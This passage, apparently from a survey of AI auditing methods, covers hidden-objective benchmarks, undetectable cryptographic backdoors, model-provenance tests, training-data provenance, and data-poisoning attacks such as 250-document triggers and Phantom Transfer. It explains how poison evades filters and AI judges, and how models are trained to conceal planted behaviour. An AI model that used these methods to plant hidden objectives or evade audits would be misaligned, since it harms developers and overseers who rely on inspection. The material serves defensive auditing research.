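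These success rates may overstate how well the agent would do in a real audit, where nobody would grade its ten guesses and pick out the right one. All 56 models also had a planted behaviour, so the results don't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that has none.

The planted behaviours are not always reliable either. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models based on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B. Only 7 showed their planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than the original Qwen. The study's own detection method, which fine-tunes a limited number of the model's parameters, worked on all 7. Because these models were chosen for showing their behaviour clearly, the result can't be compared directly with AuditBench's averages.

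### Objectives that nobody planted

Auditors mostly want to find objectives that arose by accident, which are probably harder to find than those trained in deliberately. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues showing that short, narrow fine-tuning changes a small and interpretable part of a model's activations. An objective that emerged gradually over a long training run might be spread more widely. AuditBench's easiest models were also trained on descriptions of their own behaviour, which is an unlikely way for an accidental objective to arise. On the other hand, AuditBench's developers trained the models to conceal their behaviour, and a model with an accidental fault might not conceal it.

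The evidence from real faults is encouraging but limited. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions of the model's activations, which suggested that it persistently represented the user as a non-native English speaker. This led them to faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had not. The tool helped to explain a symptom that was already obvious, though. Anthropic also announced on its *Alignment Science Blog* in January 2026 that its pre-release audits can catch a model trained as an overt saboteur, which is again an easier target than one that hides its aims.

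Nobody can calculate a detection rate for accidental hidden objectives, because nobody knows how many have gone undetected. AuditBench's figure of 22.2% for its hardest models is probably a better guide than the 51.3% for its easiest, but Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which kind of training produces models most like future ones.

### A theorem about undetectable backdoors

An attacker may be able to hide a backdoor so well that no examination of the weights would reveal it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that this is possible for some models, if certain standard problems in cryptography are as hard as cryptographers believe. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved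 by changing it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount.

Here, a backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish a classifier produced by the honest training procedure from one produced by the dishonest procedure noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. For *black-box undetectability*, the algorithm can only query the classifier, while for *white-box undetectability* it also gets the classifier's complete description, including the weights.

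The black-box construction works on any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. The attacker adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature for the rest and, if it is, determines the output. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. But Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights.

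The white-box construction does hide the backdoor from someone who reads the weights, but only in much simpler networks. One version uses a classifier of the form

sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

where x is the input. The honest procedure picks the numbers in each gᵢ at random, never changes them, and trains only the wᵢ. The attacker picks the gᵢ from a distribution that looks random but has a hidden pattern along a secret direction. Adding the key to x then shifts each cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign, and so does the decision. To detect the pattern, an auditor would have to solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers think are too hard, and on which they base encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

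In this construction, the attacker uses the correct data and the correct training procedure, and tampers only with the source of random numbers. An auditor with the weights, the data and the random numbers could still find nothing wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers, or have several parties generate them jointly so that no single party controls them.

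The theorem shows that some backdoors are undetectable, but real ones may not be. Its white-box version covers networks with one hidden layer of random weights that stay fixed during training, whereas developers adjust all the layers of a language model over many steps. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept and leave open whether the backdoor would survive such training. The backdoor would also be fragile, since anyone who saw a single input before and after it was altered to trigger the backdoor could subtract one version from the other and obtain the key.

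Detection also depends on how the backdoor was inserted. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors from poisoned data would probably fail their test of undetectability, because known statistical methods can find traces of them. Kaneko's theorem rules out one kind of cryptographic protection for such backdoors but doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice them. An insider who can change the weights directly has more options. Kaneko cites 2024 work by Draguns and colleagues, who built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

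### A growing need for white-box tools

Researchers have scaled back their ambition to understand models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from reverse-engineering whole networks to working directly on practical safety problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announces a similar shift at Anthropic towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

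Lindsey considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that read a model's activations, partly because black-box monitoring may be getting weaker. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model. If more of the reasoning happens only in the activations, auditors will depend more on these tools.

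## Inferring undisclosed data and training stages from the model

The tests described so far examine what a model does. An auditor without records may also want to know how the developer made it, such as which texts the developer used for training or which existing model it started with. The auditor can sometimes test a guess about part of this history, though nobody can reconstruct all of it from the weights.

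### Has the model trained on this document?

*Membership inference* means working out whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Training reduces a model's prediction error on the text it trains on, so the auditor checks whether the text surprises the model less than it should. If a text x has n tokens and the model gives it probability μ(x), its surprise per token is

−(1/n) log μ(x)

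In the simplest version, the auditor concludes that the model trained on any text whose surprise falls below some threshold.

But some texts have low surprise for other reasons. A software licence, a psalm or a press release that many websites reprinted is easy to predict, even for a model that never trained on that copy. The auditor can correct for this by subtracting the surprise of a *reference model*, a second model that did not train on the text, at the same text. The correction is imperfect because the two models differ in other ways, and few developers publish enough about their data for anyone to be sure what a reference model trained on.

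False positives matter most when the auditor checks many documents and few of them were in the training data. Suppose a test detects half of the documents a model trained on and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If 100 out of 10,000 documents were in the training data, the auditor gets 50 correct hits and 99 false ones. The signal from a single document is also weak. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* that recent training examples leave the strongest traces in a model, and that later examples weaken the traces of earlier ones.

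### Testing a whole dataset

An auditor can get a stronger signal by testing a whole collection, such as a newspaper's archive. In *dataset inference*, which Maini and colleagues proposed in 2021, the auditor compares the model's performance on the suspected training set with its performance on similar texts that were not in training. Averaging over many documents reduces the noise. For example, if training lowers a document's surprise by 0.01 on average, and surprise varies across documents with a standard deviation of about 0.5, then with 45,000 documents in each group the difference between the groups would be three times its standard error, which is unlikely to arise by chance.

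However, the two groups must differ only in whether the model trained on them. If the auditor compares a newspaper's old articles with articles published after the model's training, the newer ones would have higher surprise even if the model had never trained on the archive, because they mention people and events it has no information about. A proper comparison set has to come from the same source and period, and someone has to have set it aside at random before training began. Few publishers have had a reason to do this, and an auditor who suspects the developer can't rely on the developer to say which documents it left out.

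The comparison set also has to stay secret. Kuditipudi and colleagues note that a developer who obtained it could train on it as well, and the difference between the groups would disappear. Because the set is secret, outsiders can't repeat the test. A much larger set would be harder to neutralise in this way, but its owner couldn't use any of the documents in it for training.

### Traces of training order

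Kuditipudi and colleagues developed a method that needs no comparison set. Developers usually shuffle their training data, so easily predicted documents are as likely to come early as late. If a model gives higher probability to the documents that came later in one shuffled order, the best explanation is that it, or a model it descends from, trained on the documents in that order.

Their statistic is the rank correlation between each document's position tᵢ and

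log μ(xᵢ) − log μ₀(xᵢ)

where μ is the model under suspicion and μ₀ is a reference model. To see whether the result could be chance, the auditor can shuffle the positions 1,000 times and recalculate the correlation each time. If the true order gives a higher correlation than every shuffle, the *p-value*, the probability of a result this extreme if the model had no connection with the training run, is about 1 in 1,000. In practice a standard formula gives the p-value directly.

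The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but they become clearly detectable with enough documents. For a correlation of 0.01, increasing the number of documents from 10,000 to a million lowers the p-value from about 0.16, which is not statistically significant, to about 10⁻²³.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of models whose developers published the training data in the order it was used. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. Three of the weakest results came from small models that fine-tuning had badly damaged, judging by their much higher prediction error on ordinary text. The traces were still detectable in a version of OLMo that had trained on another 544 billion tokens after the tested stretch, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰, although this test took 64 million tokens of queries.

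The experiments also exposed an error in the documentation of the model pythia-2.8b-deduped. It lists the training data as a version of the Pile, a public collection of text, with duplicates removed. But the model's predictions followed the order of the original Pile, duplicates included (p = 10⁻⁶⁰). Apparently nobody had noticed the error, although researchers often use this model to study how training works.

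The auditor could detect this only because the Pythia training order was public. An auditor can test a suspected model just by querying it, but also needs the ordered data from the training run that the model may descend from. Commercial developers rarely publish that data, though they can run the test themselves. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers could let outsiders check the result by disclosing the order of a harmless part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

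### Testing descent from the weights

An auditor who has the weights of both models can run a more powerful test of whether one descends from the other. The test uses the thousands of *hidden units* in each layer. Each unit has a row of weights, which it uses to calculate one number from the layer's input. The order of the units is arbitrary, because swapping two of them along with all their connections leaves the model's output unchanged. Developers fill the rows with random numbers before training, so there is no particular reason for the 17th unit in one model to resemble the 17th in a separately trained model. Fine-tuning changes the numbers in each row but not the order of the rows.

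Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, therefore pair each unit i in one model with a similar unit π(i) in the other, choosing the pairs to make the total similarity as high as possible. Then they calculate

r = 1 − 6 Σ(π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1))

where h is the number of units. If every unit is paired with the one in the same position, r is 1. For a layer with only four units, pairing 1, 2, 3 and 4 with 3, 1, 4 and 2 gives r = 0. If the models are unrelated, every pairing is equally likely, so the p-value for any r follows from a known formula. The researchers then combine the p-values from all the layers.

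The researchers applied the test to all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture as Meta's Llama 7B, and it identified all 69 related pairs. For Llama 2 and its descendant Llemma, the p-value was below 10⁻³⁰⁷, even though Llemma had trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 itself. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descends from Llama 2. When the researchers trained two models on the same data from different random starting weights, the test did not identify them as related.

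A developer who wants to hide a model's parentage can defeat this test by reordering the hidden units. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test for this case. Each hidden unit in these models has two rows of weights, and reordering has to move both together. The second test matches the two models' units twice, once using each kind of row, and checks whether the two matchings agree. Its results are not exact p-values, but they behaved like p-values on 141 pairs of unrelated models and were close to zero for every related pair. They stayed very small when the researchers replaced a layer's hidden units with twice as many new ones and trained those from scratch. The test can also show which layers of a large model someone reused in a smaller one.

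Neither test detects *distillation*, in which one model learns from another's answers. Zhu and colleagues define a distilled model as independent if it started from its own random weights. By that definition Olmo 3 is independent of DeepSeek R1, even though it learned to reason partly by imitating R1's answers. A negative result therefore wouldn't help an auditor find out what Olmo 3 might have learned from R1.

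### Testing descent from the answers

Most commercial developers don't release their models' weights, so auditors have to compare the models' answers instead. It is hard to decide how much similarity is suspicious, because Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independent models with similar training data can behave more alike than a model and one derived from it. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena (2025) set a baseline using a range of unrelated models as controls. They conclude that a model descends from the suspected parent only if it agrees with that parent significantly more often than the controls do.

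Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, choose the questions more carefully. Like a teacher checking for copying, they look for shared mistakes, which are better evidence than shared correct answers. From 3,000 multiple-choice questions in a public test, they pick those that the parent model answers wrongly, confidently, and in the same way whatever the order of the options. They discard questions where an unrelated model tends to make the same mistake, and keep the best 40. The suspect model then answers each question four times with the options in different positions, and its score is the share of the 160 answers that match the parent's.

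Selecting the questions makes it much easier to tell a fine-tuned version of a model from an unrelated one. On 40 random questions, Qwen-2.5-7B agreed with its own fine-tuned version on 32 and with an unrelated Qwen model on 21. On 40 selected questions, the figures were 39 and 10.

Across 770 pairs of models, Zhang and colleagues' method, Stemma, detected 87.8% of the related pairs at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the unrelated ones. Four older methods detected only 7% to 19%, because many of the models received their questions in different formats. When every model received plain text without chat formatting, the best older method detected 81.6% and Stemma 89.8%, so Stemma's advantage comes mainly from handling the way companies deploy their models. Stemma also detected 93.5% of related pairs in a separate trial in which the suspect models had unfamiliar system prompts, retrieved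 documents or altered sampling settings.

A 1% error rate is still high for an auditor with no particular parent in mind, who should expect about one false match when comparing a model with 100 possible parents. Zhang and colleagues warn against basing an accusation on the score alone. Their models had at most 14 billion weights, and they didn't test the method against a developer who tries to evade it, for example by training the model to answer public test questions differently.

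### What the fine-tuning was about

Knowing a model's parent also helps an auditor investigate the training that followed. Staeves and colleagues list the original model among the evidence a forensic investigator should look for, because comparing it with the final version can show what the training changed.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, developed a simple way to do this. They gave the original and fine-tuned models the same 10,000 random web texts, and recorded the activations in a middle layer at each of the first five tokens. For each position they then calculated the average of

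h(fine-tuned) − h(original)

The average difference pointed to the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the web texts had nothing to do with it. When the researchers converted the difference into the words it most resembled, these included "Culinary" for a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, and "stocks" and "investments" for one trained on risky financial advice. They also added a multiple of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it wrote, which exaggerated the effects of the training. They tried this on a model that had learned a preference for cats from data consisting only of number sequences. Asked for a joke about a barista, it wrote about "a cozy cat coffee". In this case the difference revealed what the model had learned, but not what the data looked like.

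To measure how informative these traces were, the researchers gave them to an AI agent that had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning in 33 models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. With the traces and five chances to question the models, the agent got at least the general subject right for 91% of them, compared with 39% when it had fifty chances but no traces. It gave a largely complete description for only 30% of the models with the traces and 1% without them.

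The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can reduce its error by always being slightly biased towards cakes. When Minder and colleagues removed this bias, the models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two out of three became better at predicting ordinary text.

The traces therefore fade when the training data is more varied. Adding 4,000 ordinary web texts to 40,000 fine-tuning documents weakened the traces considerably, and in one small Llama model it removed them. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5, the score for identifying only the general subject. Adding web text also made the models learn the false facts less well, but the effect was fairly small except in the Llama model. General chat training, which covers many subjects, left almost no readable trace even without added web text.

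This makes it harder to find a training stage that a developer wanted to conceal. Lamerton and Roger's diluted training sets had between 7 and 31 ordinary conversations for every poisoned one. The results for web documents may not carry over exactly to conversations, but at those ratios the traces would probably be very faint.

An older ancestor of the model can replace the version from immediately before the fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues repeated the experiment with the model as it was before any chat training. The difference then covered all of the chat training as well as the narrow fine-tuning, yet the agent did about as well. For a model built on a published one, an auditor could therefore use a descent test to identify the ancestor and download it. If the developer trained the model from scratch and released only the final version, the auditor has no public earlier version to compare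 it with, and needs either the developer's checkpoints or tools that examine a single model.

### Composer 2 and its undisclosed parent

In March 2026 Anysphere, the American company that makes the programming tool Cursor, released the coding model Composer 2. Anysphere said in its announcement that it had made the model by further training a base model, but did not name the base model. It was Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

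According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a developer called Fynn discovered this within hours. Fynn routed Cursor's internet traffic through a program that recorded it, and found the model name "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast" in the requests. The "rl" presumably stands for reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* instead credits the discovery to Kimi employees who investigated the model. Both accounts could be true, since several people may have looked into it at once.

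A name in a request is only a label, and engineers sometimes leave old labels in place, but both companies confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger admitted that leaving Kimi out of the announcement had been "a miss", and Moonshot said that Cursor had used its model under a commercial arrangement with a hosting company, Fireworks AI. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company compared several candidates and chose Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion weights. It then continued pretraining on data that was mostly code, extended the length of text the model could handle, did a short round of supervised fine-tuning, and finished with reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Rush names the same base model in *A technical report on Composer 2*, on the company's website.

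Nobody seems to have needed a statistical test, and it isn't clear that one would have worked. Outsiders could not compare the weights, because Cursor offers Composer 2 only through its own product. Moonshot could have looked for traces of the order of its training data, but other auditors don't have that order. Someone could have compared the models' answers, though Composer 2 is about 75 times as large as the largest model in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Cursor had also changed the Kimi base a great deal. VentureBeat reports that, according to Cursor executive Lee Robinson, only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the base, so Cursor's own training used about three times as much.

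Fynn's method depended on a mistake by Cursor, which had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model and quickly blocked it again for Composer 2. If Cursor had blocked it from the start, or had just renamed the model, the public might have gone on thinking that Composer 2 had a different origin.

The disclosure led two committee chairmen in the US Congress to write to Anysphere about Composer 2 in April 2026, as part of an investigation into Chinese AI models (House Homeland Security Committee, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks*, 2026). But much of the history is still unknown. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the successor, Composer 2.5, also builds on Kimi K2.5, and that Cursor has not disclosed the data it used for the additional training.

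## Tracing and inspecting the training data

An auditor who has the training data doesn't have to infer its contents from the model. The auditor can trace each document to its origin and inspect the text for poison or other unwanted material. Tracing depends on what the developer recorded when collecting the data, since web pages change.

### What a provenance record should contain

A *provenance record* sets out where data or a model came from and what people or programs did to it. For training data, Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers record the web address and collection time of each page and every later change to the text. For *synthetic data*, meaning text that an AI model wrote, they also want the record to identify the model behind each example. Hashes tie these entries to particular files. A full record might look like this:

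| Entry | Web page | AI-written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Full address, and the crawl or vendor that supplied it | Model name and version, instructions and settings |
| Date | Time of collection | Time of writing |
| First hash | The page as collected | The answer as written |
| Changes | Each filter or edit, in order, with the program's version | The same |
| Last hash | The text that went into training | The same |

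An auditor can use the date to look for the matching version of a page in its edit history or a public web archive. The auditor can then use the two hashes and the filter programs to rerun the filters on the original page and check that the same text comes out. Most text filters give exactly the same result when rerun, unlike training, which rarely does. The exceptions are filters that rely on an AI model's judgement.

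At about 200 bytes per document, the record for 260 million documents takes up 52 gigabytes, while the text takes up roughly a terabyte. Protecting the record takes more effort than storing it. Banerjee and Aarne suggest storage that nobody can overwrite, copies in several places, regular re-hashing, and a rule that more than one person must approve any change to a dataset. These measures also protect any false entries in the record.

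Chinese national standards cover some of this. According to Digital Policy Alert, a standard on pretraining and fine-tuning data calls for source information on every sample, and for the model version and date on fine-tuning examples that an AI model wrote. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a broader standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, describes how to check such records. The assessor picks at least 1,000 random items from the data that the developer collected itself, and each must have a collection record with details such as its source and a timestamp. If all 1,000 pass, the assessor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of items lack a record, though in a set of 260 million documents that could still be as many as 780,000.

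### Abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a public dataset of more than five billion links to web images, with accompanying text. Developers trained Stable Diffusion, a popular series of image generators, on parts of it. Testers already knew that some image generators could produce sexual images of children. According to Fortune (2023), researchers had thought the models did this by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and from harmless photographs of children. The models' output was consistent with that explanation.

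Inspecting the dataset showed that the explanation was incomplete. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group on online abuse, reported that LAION-5B included real abuse images. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) compared the images with hashes of known abuse material, which child-protection organisations collect so that others can recognise an image without looking at it. An ordinary hash matches only an exact copy, so Thiel also used PhotoDNA, a *perceptual hash*, which gives similar results for resized or slightly altered copies of a picture. He then searched for images that resembled the known ones, and outside parties verified many of the images he found.

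The investigators found more than 3,000 suspected images, and outside parties confirmed 1,008 of them, or about one for every five million links. A random sample of 4,000 links would have had less than a one in a thousand chance of including a confirmed image. Hash matching worked because the investigators already had a list of what to look for. The finding does not establish how much these images contributed to what the generators could produce, but no test of a generator could have shown that the images were in the data.

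Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset possessed abuse material unless they had taken extraordinary steps to prevent it. LAION, the organisation behind the dataset, withdrew it and later published a new version with thousands of links removed, as 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024) reports. Removing a link does not change a model already trained on the image, so the Stanford group also wanted platforms to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion for download.

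Amazon had the opposite problem. It inspected its data but could not trace it. Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) reports that the company found hundreds of thousands of suspected items during 2025 and removed them before training. All of them matched the hashes of known images, according to Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school. But Amazon said only that the material came from external sources and that it had no further details to give, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. Child-safety officials complained that the missing details could stop the police from finding the perpetrators and protecting the victims. An address and a date for each image would have given investigators somewhere to start.

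### How few poisoned documents are enough

Lists of known hashes do not help against poison that nobody has seen before, and an attacker may need very little of it. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

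After training, the researchers added the trigger to 300 prompts and measured how improbable the models' continuations became. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. With 100, the attack failed. Model size made little difference, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the tokens in the largest models' training data.

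Earlier researchers measured poison as a percentage of the data. One group used 0.1%, which would be 260,000 documents in a set of 260 million, and few attackers could plant that many unnoticed. If an attack needs only 250 documents regardless of the training set's size, a larger set doesn't protect the developer and makes the poison harder to find.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, but mixed in examples in which it complied after a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

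These experiments do not show that 250 web pages could corrupt a released chatbot. Gibberish is easy to teach and not very useful to an attacker. In a related experiment, a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German gradually weakened as training continued on clean text. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors would survive the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant. More complicated behaviour probably takes more poisoned data. In Lamerton and Roger's experiments, a fixed-sentence backdoor worked every time after fewer than 1,000 training examples, while the secret loyalty needed about 60,000.

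### What a random sample can find

Still, an auditor can use the figure of 250 to estimate how many documents they would have to read. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest of these models make 260 million documents, of which about one in a million is poisoned. An auditor who reads 4,000 documents at random has about a 0.4% chance of finding at least one of the 250. To have a 95% chance, the auditor would have to read about 3.1 million, which would take one person 26 years of full-time work at a minute per document. If the 250 were among the 9.7 billion documents that Ai2 had left after removing duplicates for Olmo 3, the auditor would have to read about 116 million. The auditor also has to recognise a poisoned document, which is easy if it contains gibberish but may not be otherwise.

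China's *Basic Safety Requirements*, which took effect in November 2025, includes an appendix of reference methods for checking training data. The assessor draws at least 4,000 items from each type of data, such as text or images, and people check them by hand. At least 96% must pass. Software then checks at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that must pass.

The rule is meant to catch what the standard calls illegal and unhealthy information, of which it lists 29 types, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, pornography, discrimination by age or region, and violations of copyright or privacy. A sample of 4,000 is large enough to measure how common such content is. If 5% of the documents were unacceptable, the sample would contain about 200 of them and would fail more than 99% of the time. If 3% were unacceptable, it would almost always pass.

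The rule is not meant to catch one document in a million, but a developer or regulator could easily mistake a pass for evidence that the data contain no poison. Even if the reader spotted a poisoned document in the sample, the dataset could still pass, because the 96% threshold allows 160 failures. The software check would cover about 25 of the 250 poisoned documents, but a list of banned keywords is unlikely to pick out random tokens. The standard separately requires developers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors and to treat any they find, for example by further fine-tuning.

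### What a filter can remove

A developer can also run a filter over every document. If the filter catches a share t of the poisoned ones, an attacker who wants 250 to get through has to plant about

250 / (1 − t)

That means 2,500 documents if the filter catches 90%, 25,000 if it catches 99%, and 250,000 if it catches 99.9%. Even 250,000 would be less than 0.1% of the 260 million. Banerjee and Aarne do a similar calculation for a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens. They conclude that an attacker could still succeed against a filter that catches 99.9% of poison by poisoning 0.00029% of the data.

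A moderate filter may still be worth having. If an attacker plants exactly 250 documents and the filter catches 60%, only 100 remain, which was too few in Souly and colleagues' experiments. An attacker who has to publish 25,000 pages instead of 250 also does more work and leaves more traces, such as repeated phrases or a cluster of new websites.

The formula also overstates the defender's chances because it assumes that each poisoned document has an independent chance of being caught. An insider who has read the filter's code can reduce t to zero. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want developers to keep their filters secret and divide the work on them among separate teams. They also suggest occasionally planting known bad documents to check that nobody has disabled or weakened the filter. This test measures t only for the kinds of poison that the developer plants.

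Filters also flag harmless documents. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a filter would flag about 260,000 of the 260 million documents, so even if it caught all 250 poisoned ones, fewer than one flagged document in 1,000 would be poisoned. A developer can delete everything the filter flags, which usually does little harm unless the false alarms are concentrated in valuable material such as unusual program code. But an auditor who wants to know whether somebody attacked the model would need to examine the flagged documents, and reading them all at a minute each would take one person more than two years of full-time work.

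### An AI monitor for training data

AI models can read much faster than people. Lamerton and Roger had one, Claude Haiku 4.5, read samples of the diluted datasets from their secret-loyalty experiment. They drew 100 conversations at random from each dataset, and the monitor rated each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was. They then counted how many of those with the top rating were really poisoned:

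| Poisoned share of the dataset | Top-rated conversations | Of these, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

Lamerton and Roger argue that a single flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation, and the monitor did better than their black-box tests of the finished models. But the counts are so small that one out of three is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 91%. A sample of 100 from the first dataset would contain about 12 poisoned conversations, so the monitor probably gave fewer than half of them its top rating.

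The poisoned shares are also about 20,000 to 80,000 times the 0.00016% in Souly and colleagues' largest models, although the former are shares of conversations and the latter is a share of tokens. The monitor gave its top rating to 6 of the roughly 278 ordinary conversations across the three samples, or about 2%. At that rate, it would raise more than five million false alarms in 260 million documents. It is therefore better suited to fine-tuning data than to text from the open web, because fine-tuning datasets are small and an attacker might control a noticeable share of one.

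### Poison that looks like ordinary text

The poisoned conversations were easier for the monitor to detect because they openly encouraged extreme acts. Poison can be much less visible. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect called *subliminal learning*, which *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) recounts. They had a model with a preference for owls write strings of numbers, then trained a second model on those numbers. The second model developed the same preference, although its training data never mentioned owls.

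Nobody is sure how this works. One hypothesis is that a model's starting weights happen to link certain tokens with owls, so a preference for owls slightly changes which numbers the model writes. Another model with the same starting weights has the same links, so it develops the preference when trained on those numbers. This would explain why the effect almost disappeared when researchers trained Qwen on text from GPT-4o, which has different starting weights. It is also why Banerjee and Aarne consider it critical to record which model wrote each synthetic example, and advise developers to be especially careful with text written by the model they are training.

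Draganov and colleagues developed a related attack, Phantom Transfer, that works between unrelated models. They instructed one model to feel positively about an arbitrarily chosen target (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom) and to answer 52,000 everyday requests briefly. The researchers then removed every answer that seemed to refer to the target and trained other models on the rest. One of the remaining answers, to a question about what an API is, was "A software intermediary." The trained models learned to write short answers, as their developer might have wanted, but also acquired the hidden preference. When asked 50 versions of a question about their favourite thing in some category, they often named the target, while models trained on clean answers almost never did.

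The researchers then tried to clean the data. In their strictest test, an AI judge received a full description of the attack, including the target, and removed whatever it found suspicious. They also had another model paraphrase every answer. The table shows the judge's detection rate and how often GPT-4.1 named the target after training on the data. The random removal column is a baseline in which the researchers deleted 10% of the examples at random.

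| Target | Poisoned examples the judge detected | Named after random removal | Named after the judge's removals | Named after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 1.4% | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Reagan | 2.3% | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 2.8% | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.8% | 50% | 56% | 44% |

No method in the main tests detected more than 6% of the poisoned examples. A check for unusual word frequencies caught about 5% of them, but it flagged clean examples nearly as often. The same checks worked well against more conventional attacks. The word check and a judge without special information both found every example that contained a fixed trigger word. A judge that knew the code removed all 1,035 examples of a hidden encoding.

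Draganov and colleagues report that Phantom Transfer survived eleven data-level defences. One of these, the random removal, is not really a defence, and some of the others did have an effect. Rewriting the answers reduced the rate at which the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini named Reagan from 78% to 24%. A classifier trained on actual poisoned examples stopped the attack for Stalin, but not for the other three targets. No real defender would have such examples in advance, so it still seems right to conclude that someone who reads the data, even with a good idea of what to look for, can't rely on finding this kind of poison. The researchers did not formally test human readers, but they could see nothing wrong with the examples.

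The attack is limited because its success depended on the poisoned share of the data, whereas in Souly and colleagues' experiments the number of poisoned examples mattered. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked about as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Most of the experiments with this attack used entirely poisoned data. A stranger who publishes a few hundred web pages therefore could not carry it out, but a vendor who supplies most of a fine-tuning dataset could, as could an employee who controls the model that generates the dataset.

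Tests of the finished models found some of what the data checks had missed. When the researchers asked a pro-Reagan model directly about its preferences, an AI judge flagged a problem in 100% of cases, but it also did so in 30% of cases for a clean model. Petri barely distinguished the two, and prefilled answers gave mixed results.

The researchers also trained backdoored models, in which a mention of Reagan triggered a preference for Catholicism. Half of the training data for these models was clean. Direct questions and prefilled answers worked much less well on them, and the data checks again failed to stop the attack. A fondness for a religion or a president is a mild hidden behaviour, and Draganov and colleagues did not test whether the method could teach anything more complex.

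### Working out what a dataset teaches

A dataset can have an effect that is hard to see in any single example. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, try to predict that effect before training. They work with the pairs of preferred and rejected answers that developers use for preference tuning. A sparse autoencoder turns both answers into features, such as a refusal or a religious topic, and the researchers group features that tend to occur together. For each feature group they calculate a number u, which measures how much more often those features appear in the preferred answer than in the rejected one. They then compare one part of the dataset with the rest:

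Δ = (average u in this part) − (average u in the rest)

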